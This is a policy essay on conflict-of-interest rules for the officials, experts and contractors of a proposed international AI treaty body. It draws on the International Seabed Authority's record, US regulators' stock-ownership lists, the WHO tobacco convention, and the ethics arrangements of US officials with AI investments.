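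Article 163 applies to these experts, yet U4 found that members from Germany, Korea and Japan listed employers that hold exploration contracts, with no apparent consequences. Their governments may not consider a salary from a public institute a financial interest. An AI treaty should define financial interests to include salaries as well as shares.

If only people without current ties to developers could sit on the committee that drafts and votes on the advice, many of the best-informed people would be excluded, because an unpaid expert needs another income, often from a developer. The treaty body could still hear them as witnesses, with their employers' names on the record. This arrangement loses less knowledge than a complete ban on contact, and it keeps people with an exclusive tie to one company from voting. This group showed the clearest bias in Pham-Kanter's study of drug committees.

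Contractors are firms and individuals that the treaty body hires for particular jobs, which might include running its chip-tracking software or testing a suspicious model. Organisations can contract out even central work. The Los Angeles Times asked the International Seabed Authority why it had temporarily contracted out budget oversight to a Hong Kong company that makes protein from insects. In the newspaper's *Statements provided by attorney for International Seabed Authority* (2022), the Authority's lawyer declined to discuss individual cases but said that temporary recruitment did not require competitive bidding.

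The treaty body's staff rules do not cover outside firms, but it can bind them by contract. The contract should bar the firm from working for developers during the job, require it to impose the same terms on its subcontractors, and let the treaty body cancel if the firm breaks those terms. The Seabed Authority faces a similar problem with mining companies' subcontractors, which it can bind only through the mining companies' contracts.

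A treaty body has no authority over an official's spouse or dependants. The Seabed Authority's draft regulations forbade staff to use their office to enrich family or friends, but their ban on financial interests did not mention relatives' holdings. A staff member could apparently comply with the ban by transferring her shares to her husband. An AI treaty body should therefore treat shares held by a spouse or dependent child as the official's own. It cannot order a spouse to leave a job at a developer, so most officials whose spouses work for one should recuse themselves from that developer's cases, and a candidate for director-general in that position should not get the post.

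### The Seabed Authority's record

Michael Lodge, a British lawyer, won election as the Authority's secretary-general in 2016. The Los Angeles Times reported that he had appeared in a 2018 promotional video for DeepGreen, a mining company now called The Metals Company, which was then looking for investors. That year he also hosted a dinner in Houston for its chief executive and other mining executives, and helped two executives of another company, GSR, unveil a mining machine on stage in Belgium. At a private meeting in Warsaw, he told mining executives that he had no major concerns about contractors' performance. Sandor Mulsow, formerly the Authority's top environmental official, said that letting the Authority regulate mining was like asking a wolf to look after sheep. Council members later complained that Lodge had pushed diplomats to speed up the start of mining, according to Islands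 Business' *Leader of International Seabed Mining Agency admonished by diplomats*.

The Authority disputed the newspaper's findings. Its lawyer said that meetings and site visits were a proper part of the secretary-general's work and that the Authority had little control over how others used the pictures. The lawyer also pointed out that the Council and Assembly decide the mining rules, and that no audit had ever reported improper spending. U4 found no sign of an independent investigation and no mechanism for one, so the allegations remain untested.

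Even if all these contacts took place, they probably would not have breached Article 168, because a dinner or a video appearance is not a financial interest. A ban on owning shares does little about an official who identifies with the industry. To address that problem, a treaty body needs a public record of meetings and hospitality, and rules against promoting a developer.

In August 2024 Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer, defeated Lodge by 79 votes to 34 (Associated Press, *International Seabed Authority elects new secretary general amid concerns over deep-sea mining*, 2024). She supported an investigation into his conduct, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Seabed Mining Leader Vows To Investigate Predecessor*.

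Carvalho's changes so far concern oversight more than officials' outside ties. In 2026 the secretariat engaged the UN's internal oversight office to audit its information technology. In *Statement on Agenda Item Number 9*, Carvalho (2026) backed closer alignment with UN audit standards and reported making $1.6 million in transfers between two of the Authority's funds. Her predecessor had held back most of that money. Delegates also discussed the whistle-blowing policy in July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). U4 had recommended a public register of interests and a cooling-off period of at least 12 months between the Authority and the companies it regulates, but Carvalho's statement mentions neither.

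The Authority's relations with The Metals Company have become less close. After the company sought mining permits from the United States instead, the Authority opened an inquiry in July 2025 into whether the company was still meeting its obligations. NationofChange's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that two subsidiaries sued in June 2026, calling the process unfair. PINA, a Pacific news service, reported that the tribunal refused to block the investigation. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) notes that these are the first contentious cases brought before the Convention's seabed court. An AI developer facing a violation finding would very likely sue too, and an official's undeclared tie to one of its rivals would greatly help its case.

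Governments have also become warier. In July 2026, dozens of them objected to mining companies sitting as observers in the Assembly, according to Executive Digest's *Países contestam participação de empresas na Autoridade dos Fundos Marinhos* (2026). But the leadership changed direction because of an election, and another election could reverse that change.

Rules for individual officials would also not remove the organisation's own financial interest. The Authority is supposed to fund itself eventually from mining revenue, which gives everyone in it a reason to want mining to begin. The ISIA draft avoids this because *Article III* funds the regular budget from member states' contributions.

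### Treaty text, annex or staff rules

Treaty text is hard to weaken. Amendments to the part of the Law of the Sea Convention that contains the financial ban need consensus in the Council, so a single formal objection can stop them. Neither a secretary-general nor a majority of states that want to start mining can drop the ban on their own.

Mistakes in a treaty are equally hard to correct. The Convention still doesn't define "financial interest" or mention spouses. Governments rewrote other provisions through the 1994 agreement, but 17 of the Authority's 172 members had not joined it by March 2026.

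Staff rules are the easiest to change. The Seabed Authority's Assembly approves staff regulations that set out principles, and the secretary-general alone issues the detailed rules under them. Secretaries-general revised or amended those rules five times between 2006 and 2022. In May 2025 the secretary-general set out the structure of the whole secretariat in a bulletin (International Seabed Authority, 2025). This speed is useful for administrative matters, but a director-general should not be able to rewrite the limits on her own conduct so quickly.

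Staff rules also bind only the people who work for the director-general. Even the draft whistle-blowing policy, which the Assembly would adopt, only encourages member states to ensure that their representatives follow its principles. An AI treaty meant to bind delegates has to say so explicitly, because governments are unlikely to accept such a duty from a secretariat later.

An annex sits between the two. Under *Article III*, the conference of all member states could revise annexes on the council's recommendation, so neither the director-general nor one reluctant state would control them. States with large developers might assemble a majority to loosen the rules, so loosening the annex should take three-quarters of the member states, while a simple majority should be enough to tighten it. The annex could not permit anything that the treaty forbids.

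| Level | Who could change it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty text | Member states, by formal amendment | The bans on financial ties and private gain; who counts as an official; the duty to replace a delegate; lasting secrecy; the tribunal and who may complain to it |
| Annex | The conference, on the council's recommendation | Definitions of a developer, a financial interest and a dependant; cooling-off periods; rules on meetings, hospitality and endorsements |
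| Staff rules | The director-general | Forms, filing dates, training and standard clauses for contractors |

The treaty itself should provide for the tribunal, because the Seabed Authority spent years without a settled one. Definitions should go in the annex, since the AI industry changes so quickly that a list of developers or investments in the treaty would soon be out of date.

The core ban belongs in the treaty. It needs only a few lines, and without it the director-general or a temporary majority could remove the rules just when they became inconvenient. The arguments for putting less in the treaty are that every extra clause gives negotiators something else to argue about and that treaty rules can go unenforced, as the commission members employed by contract holders show.

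The treaty could read, "An official is any person, paid or unpaid, who makes, prepares or advises on a decision of the Agency, including a representative of a Party. No official shall have a financial interest in a developer, receive pay from one or use the office for private gain. A Party shall promptly replace any representative who breaks this rule. The Conference shall define these terms in an Annex, which it may tighten by a simple majority but loosen only by a vote of three-quarters of the Parties. No Annex or staff rule may permit what this Article forbids."

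## Which developers the bar covers, and from when

A treaty that forbids officials to have ties to "a developer" must specify which developers count. The bar could be violator-only, covering just the developers that the treaty body had already found in violation, or sector-wide, covering every developer the body could judge, including those that had broken no rule. A violator-only bar would start too late to protect the most important decisions, although it seems natural for a treaty that exists to stop developers of prohibited models.

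### How a violator-only bar misses the decisive votes

Suppose a council member owns $200,000 of shares in a developer, and a finding of a violation would cut the share price by 40 per cent. A vote to inspect the developer would put $80,000 of her money at risk. The table shows such a case at each stage of the ISIA draft.

| Stage | What she could do for the developer | What a finding would still cost her | Does a violator-only bar apply? |
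|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence arrives | Call it too weak to act on | $80,000 | No |
| The council votes on an inspection | Vote against it or ask for a delay | $80,000 | No |
| Inspectors report back | Dispute their conclusions | $80,000 | No |
| The council votes on a violation finding | Vote against it | $80,000 | No |
| The council sets penalties | Argue for mild ones | Nothing more, though harsh penalties could shrink the remaining $120,000 | Yes |

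She has already lost the $80,000 by the time the bar forces her to sell. The bar would still do some good by keeping her out of the argument over penalties and any later decision to let the developer resume training.

The pressure on her is strongest just before the bar begins. Casting the deciding vote for a finding costs her $80,000, unless market prices already reflect the result. Casting the deciding vote for an inspection that has a one-in-four chance of leading to a finding costs her $20,000 on average.

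A violator-only bar would also miss ties to the developer's competitors. If a finding against the developer raised a competitor's share price by 10 per cent, an official with $200,000 of the competitor's shares would gain $20,000, but the bar would not apply because the competitor had done nothing wrong. The bar would also not cover decisions on thresholds, which involve no violator, and it would forbid nothing until the first finding of a violation.

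### The case for the narrow rule

The best argument for a violator-only bar is that it leaves the treaty body more people to hire from a small pool of experts, many of whom own shares in a developer or work for one. But how much expertise the body would lose under a sector-wide bar depends on which ties the bar covers. An engineer can sell her shares and then be hired, so a ban on owning shares excludes only people who cannot or will not sell. Barring everyone who had ever worked for a developer would exclude far more expertise, and the timing argument does not apply to former employees with no remaining stake, because they lose no money from a finding.

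A sector-wide bar is also more intrusive. An accountant at the treaty body who will never see a case file might have to sell Amazon or Microsoft shares that her husband bought years before she applied for the job. The best ways to reduce this burden are to exempt diversified funds and give people enough time to sell.

Finally, a violator-only bar distinguishes lawbreakers from law-abiding companies, and it might discourage engineers from joining a developer of prohibited models. The deterrent is probably weak, since few engineers choose an employer with a later job at an international organisation in mind. A sector-wide bar can make the same distinction by treating proven violators more harshly.

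### Starting the bar at an allegation or an inquiry

One compromise is to start the bar earlier, when someone makes a credible allegation or the treaty body opens an inquiry. That would cover the later votes, but many inquiries would be secret, and requiring officials to sell their shares when one opened would force them to trade on inside information. The council member in the example would get her $200,000, and whoever bought the shares would bear the $80,000 loss. A burst of sales by officials might also alert the developer, even though the ISIA draft gives host states only 24 hours' notice of an inspection.

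A credible allegation is an especially poor trigger, because whoever decides whether it is credible may own shares in the developer. A state could also accuse a developer mainly to disqualify officials it disliked. Neither trigger would help with threshold decisions.

Even a sector-wide bar would leave some ties in place, such as an official's brother working at a developer. Officials with such ties should recuse themselves as soon as an inquiry into the developer concerned opens.

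A better compromise is a sector-wide bar for as long as an official serves, followed by a longer restriction on working for proven violators. The sector-wide bar removes the $80,000 before any case begins, and the longer restriction singles out lawbreakers. But an official who hopes to work for a developer under investigation would have an extra reason to vote against finding a violation, because the finding would close off the job for longer. The treaty body can avoid this by applying the longer restriction to every official who handled the case, whatever the outcome, so that an official's vote doesn't affect her prospects of working there.

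### Lists and tests that regulators already use

A sector-wide bar works only if officials can tell which companies it covers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, publishes such a list. The NRC's *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1994) bar senior officials, employees in sensitive posts, and the spouses and minor children of both from owning securities issued by any organisation on the list. The list covers holders of reactor licences, applicants for them, companies that make or sell reactors, engineering firms that serve them, much of the fuel industry, and the parent companies of all of these, whether or not they have broken a rule.

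The January 2025 edition of the list, NRC (2025), names more than a hundred organisations and applies to holdings of any size. It includes General Electric and Honeywell, which have many other businesses, and Abilene Christian University, which appears among the reactor licensees and applicants. Few people would read a university's entry as an accusation, so a list of AI developers should be just as easy to present as routine.

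When the NRC adds a company, covered employees have 30 days to report any holdings and 90 days to sell them. Until they sell, they must stay out of matters in which their holdings give them a financial stake. Ninety days would be far too long for a director-general who holds the emergency power over thresholds, so the council should take over that power until the director-general has sold the holdings.

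Someone also needs to check holdings against the list. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Prohibited Security Ownership Process* found that some required forms were late or missing, and attributed this to unclear and ineffective controls.

The FDA starts from a definition and uses a list as a guide. According to the FDA, its employees may not hold shares in a "significantly regulated organization". A company qualifies if FDA-regulated products made up at least 10 per cent of its gross sales in the previous fiscal year. A company with no such sales still qualifies if it works mainly in FDA-regulated fields, or if its research is expected to lead to a regulated product. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2007) includes amendments from 2005. An earlier edition covered companies without such sales only if they worked *solely* in those fields, which might have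 exempted a start-up with one unrelated sideline.

An AI treaty needs the wider wording, because a start-up could train a prohibited model before it sold anything. The 10 per cent test suits developers poorly, because a company that relied on advertising or online shopping could train one of the world's most capable models and still earn less than a tenth of its revenue from AI. The treaty should cover developers according to the scale of their training runs, regardless of their sales.

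The FDA updates its list monthly and warns that the list omits privately held companies and many new ones, even though the ban still applies to them. A similar list of AI companies would have omitted Anthropic until its shares began trading in November 2026. An AI treaty body could find private developers in the training reports they have to file and add them to its list.

The rule for the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telephone companies, deals better with chains of ownership. The U.S. Code's *Federal Communications Commission* bars commissioners and staff from having financial interests in companies that make regulated equipment or use the airwaves. The bar also covers any company that controls one of these, or that gets a significant part of its income from owning their securities.

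The Commission's bar applies only if a company has a "significant interest" in regulated activities. The Commission weighs how much of the company's business those activities make up, how closely it regulates the company, how much its decisions could affect the company, and what the public thinks the company does. These factors allow for unusual cases, but they don't help an employee much in working out whether she may buy shares. A treaty body could use such factors to decide which investors and suppliers to list, and then give officials only the list.

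### The tobacco convention

These American rules cover a whole industry because the regulator has power over it. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention goes further and treats the industry as an opponent. The convention came into force in 2005 and had 183 parties in March 2026, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026). Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests".

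In 2008 the parties adopted guidelines on Article 5.3 (WHO 2013). Their first principle is that the tobacco industry's interests and those of public health are in a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". Under the guidelines, governments should therefore make officials declare and sell direct interests in tobacco companies, and ban them from accepting gifts or payments from the industry. Governments should also keep the industry's employees off policy committees and national delegations, and deal with companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them. These recommendations apply to every tobacco company, including law-abiding ones.

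The guidelines are not binding in themselves. They encourage governments to follow the recommendations as far as national law allows. International organisations can use the same approach, and a WHO handbook includes a model policy for UN agencies.

The comparison between tobacco and AI holds only in part. WHO bases its principle on proof that tobacco is addictive and causes disease and death. Scher and colleagues want people to keep using existing AI models and would make exceptions for applications such as self-driving cars. The interests of a company that trains small models to read X-rays need not conflict with a treaty like theirs. But Scher and colleagues also note that many AI laboratories openly aim to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks, and those laboratories' plans would conflict with a ban on superintelligence.

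An AI treaty's bar should therefore apply as widely across the industry as the tobacco rules do, but without adopting the principle behind them. A sector-wide bar is justified because officials will judge every developer. Copying those rules' limits on contact with industry would do harm, because staff who set thresholds need technical explanations that often only developers can give.

### Who owns the leading developers

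A list of developers alone would miss some very large ties. In November 2026, Anthropic completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Officials can now buy part of Anthropic through a brokerage account, whereas before they might have needed private connections.

Two of Anthropic's competitors own large stakes in it. According to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026), Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion at the offer price and Google's about $147 billion. Both stakes are entirely non-voting shares, and Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. Chip and cloud suppliers, including Google, also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of that, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic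 after IPO* (2026).

OpenAI has some of the same backers. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Amazon had paid in full by August and held about 5 per cent of OpenAI, according to 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026) puts Microsoft's stake at 27 per cent and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation's at 26 per cent, but only the foundation appoints the board.

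These investors also do a lot of business with the developers. OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue, or about 11 per cent, in the quarter to September 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). The chip company Broadcom is also financing Anthropic's purchases of computing power through $42 billion of notes at 9 per cent interest (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

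| Company | Financial stake in Anthropic | Financial stake in OpenAI | Business with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | About 5% | At least $110 billion due from Anthropic by 2036 |
| Google | 13.4% | — | At least $121.3 billion due from Anthropic by 2033 |
| Microsoft | Part of the $26 billion purchase | About 27% | $10 billion from OpenAI in one quarter |
| Nvidia | $10 billion of the purchase | $30 billion, announced in February 2026 | Sells chips to developers |
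| Broadcom | Part of the purchase, and $42 billion of notes | — | Supplies chips to Anthropic |

If a violation finding cut Anthropic's share price by 40 per cent, Amazon's stake would lose about $64 billion. But Amazon also sells its own Nova models and might gain some of Anthropic's customers. Lichtenberg quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all its investors, customers, distributors and competitors. An ethics officer could not reliably work out which outcome an official with Amazon shares would prefer, so it is simpler to forbid the shares.

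### Parents, investors and suppliers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all train models, so a sector-wide bar covers them as developers. The bar should also treat anyone who controls a developer as a developer, whatever their legal form. That includes parent companies and the OpenAI Foundation. Nobody can buy shares in the foundation, but it gave away about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). An outside expert whose laboratory depended on one of those grants would have a tie to OpenAI.

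It is harder to decide whether the bar should cover companies that invest in a developer without controlling it. The percentage of the developer that an investor owns is a poor guide to an official's incentive, which depends on the value of the official's shares in the investor, multiplied by the fraction of the investor's worth that lies in the developer and by the percentage fall in the developer's price. If an official has $200,000 in a company that keeps 5 per cent of its worth in the developer, a 40 per cent fall would cost the official about $4,000. If the company kept half its worth in the developer, the same fall would cost the official about $40,000, even if the company owned only 1 per cent of the developer.

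A sensible rule would list any investor with at least 10 per cent of its worth in developers. An official with $200,000 in an investor left off the list could then lose at most about $8,000 from the same fall. The calculation should include loans and rights to acquire shares. Amazon, for example, holds notes that could raise its stake in Anthropic to 23.6 per cent. Broadcom's notes could lose much of their value if the treaty body seized Anthropic's hardware.

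Chip makers and cloud providers belong on the list if the treaty regulates them directly. The ISIA draft from *If Anyone Builds It* regulates many of them this way. Under Article VIII, states must control or ban research into better AI chips and how to make them, and may not assist banned research by funding or hosting it. A chip maker or cloud company could therefore put its government in breach.

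For other suppliers, the FDA's figure is a reasonable starting point. The treaty body would list any company that earned at least 10 per cent of last year's sales from developers. Even a very large company can be close to that threshold, as Microsoft's 11 per cent in a single quarter shows. Recusal can cover interests in companies below it, such as a builder with one data-centre contract. The NRC would probably list that builder, since its own list includes engineering firms that serve reactors, but far more companies supply the AI industry, and most have little at stake in any one decision.

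### Small developers and state laboratories

The bar also needs a lower limit, or it would cover every student who trains a model. The simplest limit is the threshold at which a developer must report its training or ask permission, which is 10²² FLOP in both MIRI drafts. That is low enough to cover some start-ups and university departments. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* rates an H100 chip at 990 trillion operations a second, so sixteen of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. Such a cluster cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

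The list will not include secret projects, which are the developers a treaty body should worry about most. The ban should therefore apply to any developer an official knows is over the limit, whether or not it is listed. If investigators discover a secret project, the ethics office can privately take officials with ties to it off the case, then add the project to the list once publication would no longer warn anyone.

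State laboratories should face the same rules as companies. The tobacco guidelines treat a state-owned tobacco company like any other tobacco company, keep its representatives off delegations, and separate the officials who set tobacco policy from those who manage the industry. Under an AI treaty, a ministry or army unit that trains large models would count as a developer, so its employees could not serve as officials, though people from the rest of the government could.

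Similarly, the NRC bans holding state and local government bonds only if their main purpose is to finance a reactor or a waste site. An AI treaty could likewise ban holding bonds that finance a state computing centre but allow ordinary government bonds.

### Open-weight models and past conduct

Open-weight developers, who publish their models' trained parameters for anyone to download, should count as developers even if they charge nothing. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively, both above the limit they propose. A company that only downloads and runs such a model is a user, but it becomes a developer if it trains the model further on a scale that would require it to report the training.

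Some open-weight projects rely on volunteers, who may care about a project's survival without owning any of it. Under the tobacco guidelines, applicants for public posts should declare work for the industry "whether gainful or not". An AI treaty should likewise treat a regular unpaid role in such a project as a tie, but not a single correction to its code.

The longer restriction on a developer that broke the treaty should eventually end if the developer has since complied. A permanent restriction would punish people who joined long after the offence and give the developer less reason to reform. The restriction could end a fixed number of years after inspectors confirm that the developer has complied, while the ordinary sector-wide bar continues for as long as the developer trains large models. The longer restriction should also apply to any company that takes over the developer's business.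 Otherwise the owners could avoid it by moving the models and engineers to a new company.

Training a large model before the treaty took effect would not be a violation and should not trigger the longer restriction. But the developer should still be on the list, because the treaty body would have continuing power over the model's owner. Under the ISIA draft's definitions, any further training of an older model counts as post-training, which the draft limits.

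The bar should start applying to officials when they take up their duties. It should also cover the people who set up the treaty body before the treaty takes effect, because they would write the first list.

For example, the treaty could read, "The ban on ties to developers shall apply throughout an official's service. It shall cover every developer that the Agency may judge, whether the developer's owner is public or private and whether or not the Agency has found a violation. It shall also cover any organisation, listed by the Agency or known to the official, that controls a developer or depends substantially on developers for its income or value. After an official leaves, a longer restriction shall apply to any developer that the Agency has found in violation and to any developer whose case the official handled, whatever the outcome."

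## Limits on shares, funds and other financial interests

Once an AI treaty body has a list of developers, it must decide what officials may own in them. The simplest rule is to ban all holdings, which is probably right for ordinary shares. But people from the AI industry may also have options they cannot sell, stakes in private funds that last a decade, and pension savings in index funds that hold shares in every large technology company. A rule that treated all of these alike would either miss some of the biggest interests or exclude almost everyone with savings.

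### How to treat each interest

| Interest | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| Listed shares and bonds of a developer | Sell, however small the holding |
| Unvested stock and options in a private developer | Let unvested awards lapse; sell or surrender the rest before starting work |
| Venture funds | Sell if developers make up at least 10 per cent of the fund; otherwise keep, recuse and commit no new money |
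| Index funds | Allow, with a limit for officials who work on thresholds |
| Loans | Ban loans from developers and their owners; allow ordinary bank loans |
| Royalties | Sell or sign away any that a developer pays |
| Research grants | Give up a developer's grant before voting on advice, or appear only as a witness |
| Promised donations | Treat the money as the official's own until the gift is final |
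| Bets on prediction markets | Ban any bet on developers, their models or the treaty body's decisions |

Stock awards need care because developers can use them to do officials favours. An award vests when the employee has worked long enough to keep it, and unvested awards normally lapse when someone resigns. If a developer let a departing engineer keep $2 million of unvested stock because she was joining the treaty body, it would in effect be paying her to go there, and the body should not hire anyone who accepts such a deal. Vested shares can also create a conflict if the developer is a private company, because it often has to approve a sale. An official who still held shares might need its approval while she was judging it, so she should sell them before she starts, even at a discount.

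A promise to give shares away doesn't remove the interest. An engineer who has pledged half her stock to a malaria charity still wants the price to rise, perhaps more than if she were keeping the money. An official may also run a charity to which a developer's founder has promised money. American law already covers part of this problem. In a January 2025 ethics agreement (Office of Government Ethics, 2025), Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, accepted that the interests of any organisation he served as an officer, director or trustee would count as his own, even if it didn't pay him. The agreement also required him to give up a partnership that entitled him to mineral royalties.

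Prediction markets let people bet on events, such as which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month. An inspector could bet that the council would find a violation, or bet that it wouldn't and then write a weak report. Officials don't need such bets to save for retirement, so the treaty body can ban them outright.

### Selling on time

American nominees often promise to sell assets within 90 days of confirmation and to stay out of matters affecting each asset until they have sold it. Burgum's agreement applied that deadline to 19 holdings, including Meta, Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft. Burgum (2025) reported selling Microsoft shares on 21 February, about three weeks after the Senate confirmed him. Ninety days is a generous deadline for listed shares, which are easy to sell.

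Private shares can take much longer to sell. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, owned part of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which was then private. IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* reports that the Office of Government Ethics issued a certificate for the sale of his xAI stake on 18 December 2025, seven months after he took that post, and that the Pentagon announced an agreement on 22 December to put xAI's models on its internal AI platform. Michael sold the stake after that, for a reported $24 million. He also sold stock in Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine.

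The dates do not show that Michael had any part in the xAI agreement. In his own ethics agreement, which the Office of Government Ethics (2025) also posted, he had promised to stay out of particular matters that would directly and predictably affect his holdings. But even if he recused himself, his department could still affect the value of his stake while he waited to sell. An official who takes no part in a contract can therefore still profit from it by selling afterwards.

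An AI treaty body can avoid this problem by giving recruits no confidential information until they have sold their shares. A new analyst could sell hers during a first month of training, although the director-general would still have to sell before taking office. When the body later adds a company to its list, officials may already have confidential information about it, so an outside agent should sell their shares in equal parts on dates fixed in advance. A month would be enough to sell listed shares this way.

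### Tax relief on forced sales

A forced sale can bring a large tax bill. Suppose a recruit bought shares for $100,000 that are now worth $1 million. An American in the top federal bracket would owe 23.8 per cent of the $900,000 gain, or about $214,000, in the year of the sale.

In the United States, a certificate of divestiture lets officials postpone the tax if they put the proceeds into US government bonds or diversified funds. The certificate works only if the official obtains it before selling, as Burgum's agreement notes, so officials have good reason to wait for it. It is not clear whether that explains the timing of Michael's sale. Officials can also keep a financial interest in the industry, because someone who sells Nvidia shares may put the money into an American index fund, and Nvidia will probably be one of its largest holdings.

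An international organisation cannot change national tax bills. Unless member states agree to postpone the tax, the same rule will cost some recruits a fifth of their gains and others nothing, depending on where they pay tax. The treaty should therefore require states to offer this relief, and the ethics office should issue certificates within days. The treaty body could instead compensate recruits itself, but that would mean spending public money on the people who had made the most from AI.

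### Keeping the asset and stepping aside

Burgum kept his largest technology investments. Much of his wealth is in Arthur Ventures, an investment firm he co-founded. *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands...* (Olalde, 2026), a ProPublica article, reported in November that between $18.1 million and $64.4 million of this was in AI companies. Burgum leads the administration's effort to open public land to data centres.

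His ethics agreement allowed him to keep fund stakes worth many millions, although he had to sell Microsoft shares, including one batch worth no more than $50,000. He resigned his positions at the Arthur Ventures entities, and the department decided that he did not have to sell the stakes because recusal would not substantially limit his ability to do the job.

The Interior Department told ProPublica that Burgum had met his ethics obligations and called any suggestion that his investments drive his decisions "false and completely unsupported", according to Bot Mutiny's *Burgum AI Investments and Data Centers on Public Land* (2026). Ethics lawyers told ProPublica that his investments appeared acceptable under the criminal law, which sets a high burden of proof. But Richard Painter, chief ethics lawyer in President George W. Bush's White House, said that White House would have required Burgum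 to recuse himself. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, pointed to separate rules that carry no criminal penalties but forbid creating the appearance of a conflict.

The size of the conflict is hard to judge. The estimate comes from Save Our Parks, a campaign group that classified the companies by their marketing materials. This method can include software companies that advertise AI features but may gain little from a new data centre in Nevada. Disclosure forms also give the value of holdings only in wide ranges.

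Holdings in venture funds keep changing after an official takes office. Burgum (2025) reported that one retained fund sold a stake in Jane Software in June 2025 for between $1 million and $5 million. Burgum (2025) also listed purchases of $100,001 to $250,000 in each of two funds that August and September. He may have already promised these payments, since venture investors usually commit a sum at the start and pay when the manager asks for it. Public checks also lag behind the transactions. Burgum (2026) reported a December purchase in another fund, and the Office of Government Ethics certified the report in May.

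Recusal suits a US interior secretary better than the head of an AI treaty body. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's work ranges across parks, dams and oil leases, whereas almost everything a director-general did would affect AI developers. The director-general should therefore sell her venture stakes, however large a discount buyers demand. A payroll officer could keep a fund with less than 10% of its value in AI developers, provided that she disclosed any money she had already committed to it and committed no more.

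The other cases that ProPublica found show that a list of developers can easily miss relevant assets. Steve Pearce, who runs the Bureau of Land Management, pledged to sell many of his AI investments but not his interest in Titan Development, a real estate company that has managed land acquisitions for data centres. Michael Boren, who oversees the Forest Service, reported up to $500,000 in Valar Atomics, which wants to build a data-centre complex on land that Pearce's bureau manages. He also reported about $1.5 million to $6.1 million in xAI, which SpaceX has since acquired. Spokespeople for their agencies said both men had complied with federal ethics rules. An AI treaty body should ask officials about interests in land and power projects as well as shares. Recusal will usually be enough for the land and power interests.

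### Blind trusts

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages an official's investments without telling the official what they are. This is meant to let the official keep the wealth without knowing which decisions would increase it.

An official who sets up a blind trust knows what went into it, so the trust becomes blind only as the trustee replaces those assets. A trustee can replace Microsoft shares in an afternoon but may be unable to sell a private stake for years. A founder who put $50 million of her private company's stock into a trust would know what she owned until the trustee sold it. The trustee may also be a friend, and an official who reads the news can often guess how the portfolio is doing. Some trusts are not blind at all, such as the Douglas J Burgum Revocable Trust, an ordinary arrangement for holding family property in which Burgum remained the sole trustee and beneficiary.

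An AI treaty body should accept a blind trust only if the trustee is a professional with no link to the official and has sold all the official's original holdings in AI developers. By then, an index fund or government bonds would prevent the conflict just as well and cost less. The trust is mainly useful for a rich official with a complicated portfolio, and for selling shares on a schedule that the official does not control.

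President Trump's investments show the opposite arrangement. Fortune (2026) reported that a filing the Office of Government Ethics released in May 2026 lists 3,642 trades in the first three months of the year, worth between $220 million and $750 million. *Trump reveals millions in tech and AI shares* (The News International, 2026) reports that between $6.5 million and $31 million of Microsoft shares were sold on his behalf in July. The trades alone do not show who chose them or why. The criminal conflict-of-interest law doesn't apply to presidents, so it did not require him to sell. An AI treaty body should not exempt its own head from its conflict-of-interest rules.

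### Trading on inside information

An official who has sold her shares can still make new trades on what she learns in the job, or tip off a relative. The treaty should therefore forbid officials to trade on confidential information in any market, or to pass it to anyone else, for as long as it stays secret, including after they leave. The ban should cover contractors and state delegates as well as staff.

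Proving why someone bought a share is difficult, so a simple additional rule would require officials to get approval before trading shares in any single technology company, and ban such trades in the weeks before a threshold decision. Burgum's agreement has a similar safeguard. Anyone managing his money must get his approval before buying most assets other than cash, government bonds and diversified funds. This keeps a manager from accidentally buying a conflicting asset, but it also lets Burgum know what the manager buys. In a treaty body, approval should come from the ethics office.

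### The American exemptions

The main US criminal law on conflicts of interest has no minimum amount, so in principle a single share could disqualify an official from a case. The Office of Government Ethics therefore exempts interests it considers too small or too remote to matter. The limits are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)*, and the holdings of an official's spouse and minor children count toward them along with the official's own.

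| Interest | How much an official may hold and still take part |
|---|---|
| Diversified mutual fund | No limit |
| Funds concentrated in the affected sector | $50,000 in total |
| Listed securities of the parties to a case | $15,000 in total |
| Listed securities of companies that a case affects but that are not parties | $25,000 in total |
| Listed securities affected by a general rule or policy | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in total |

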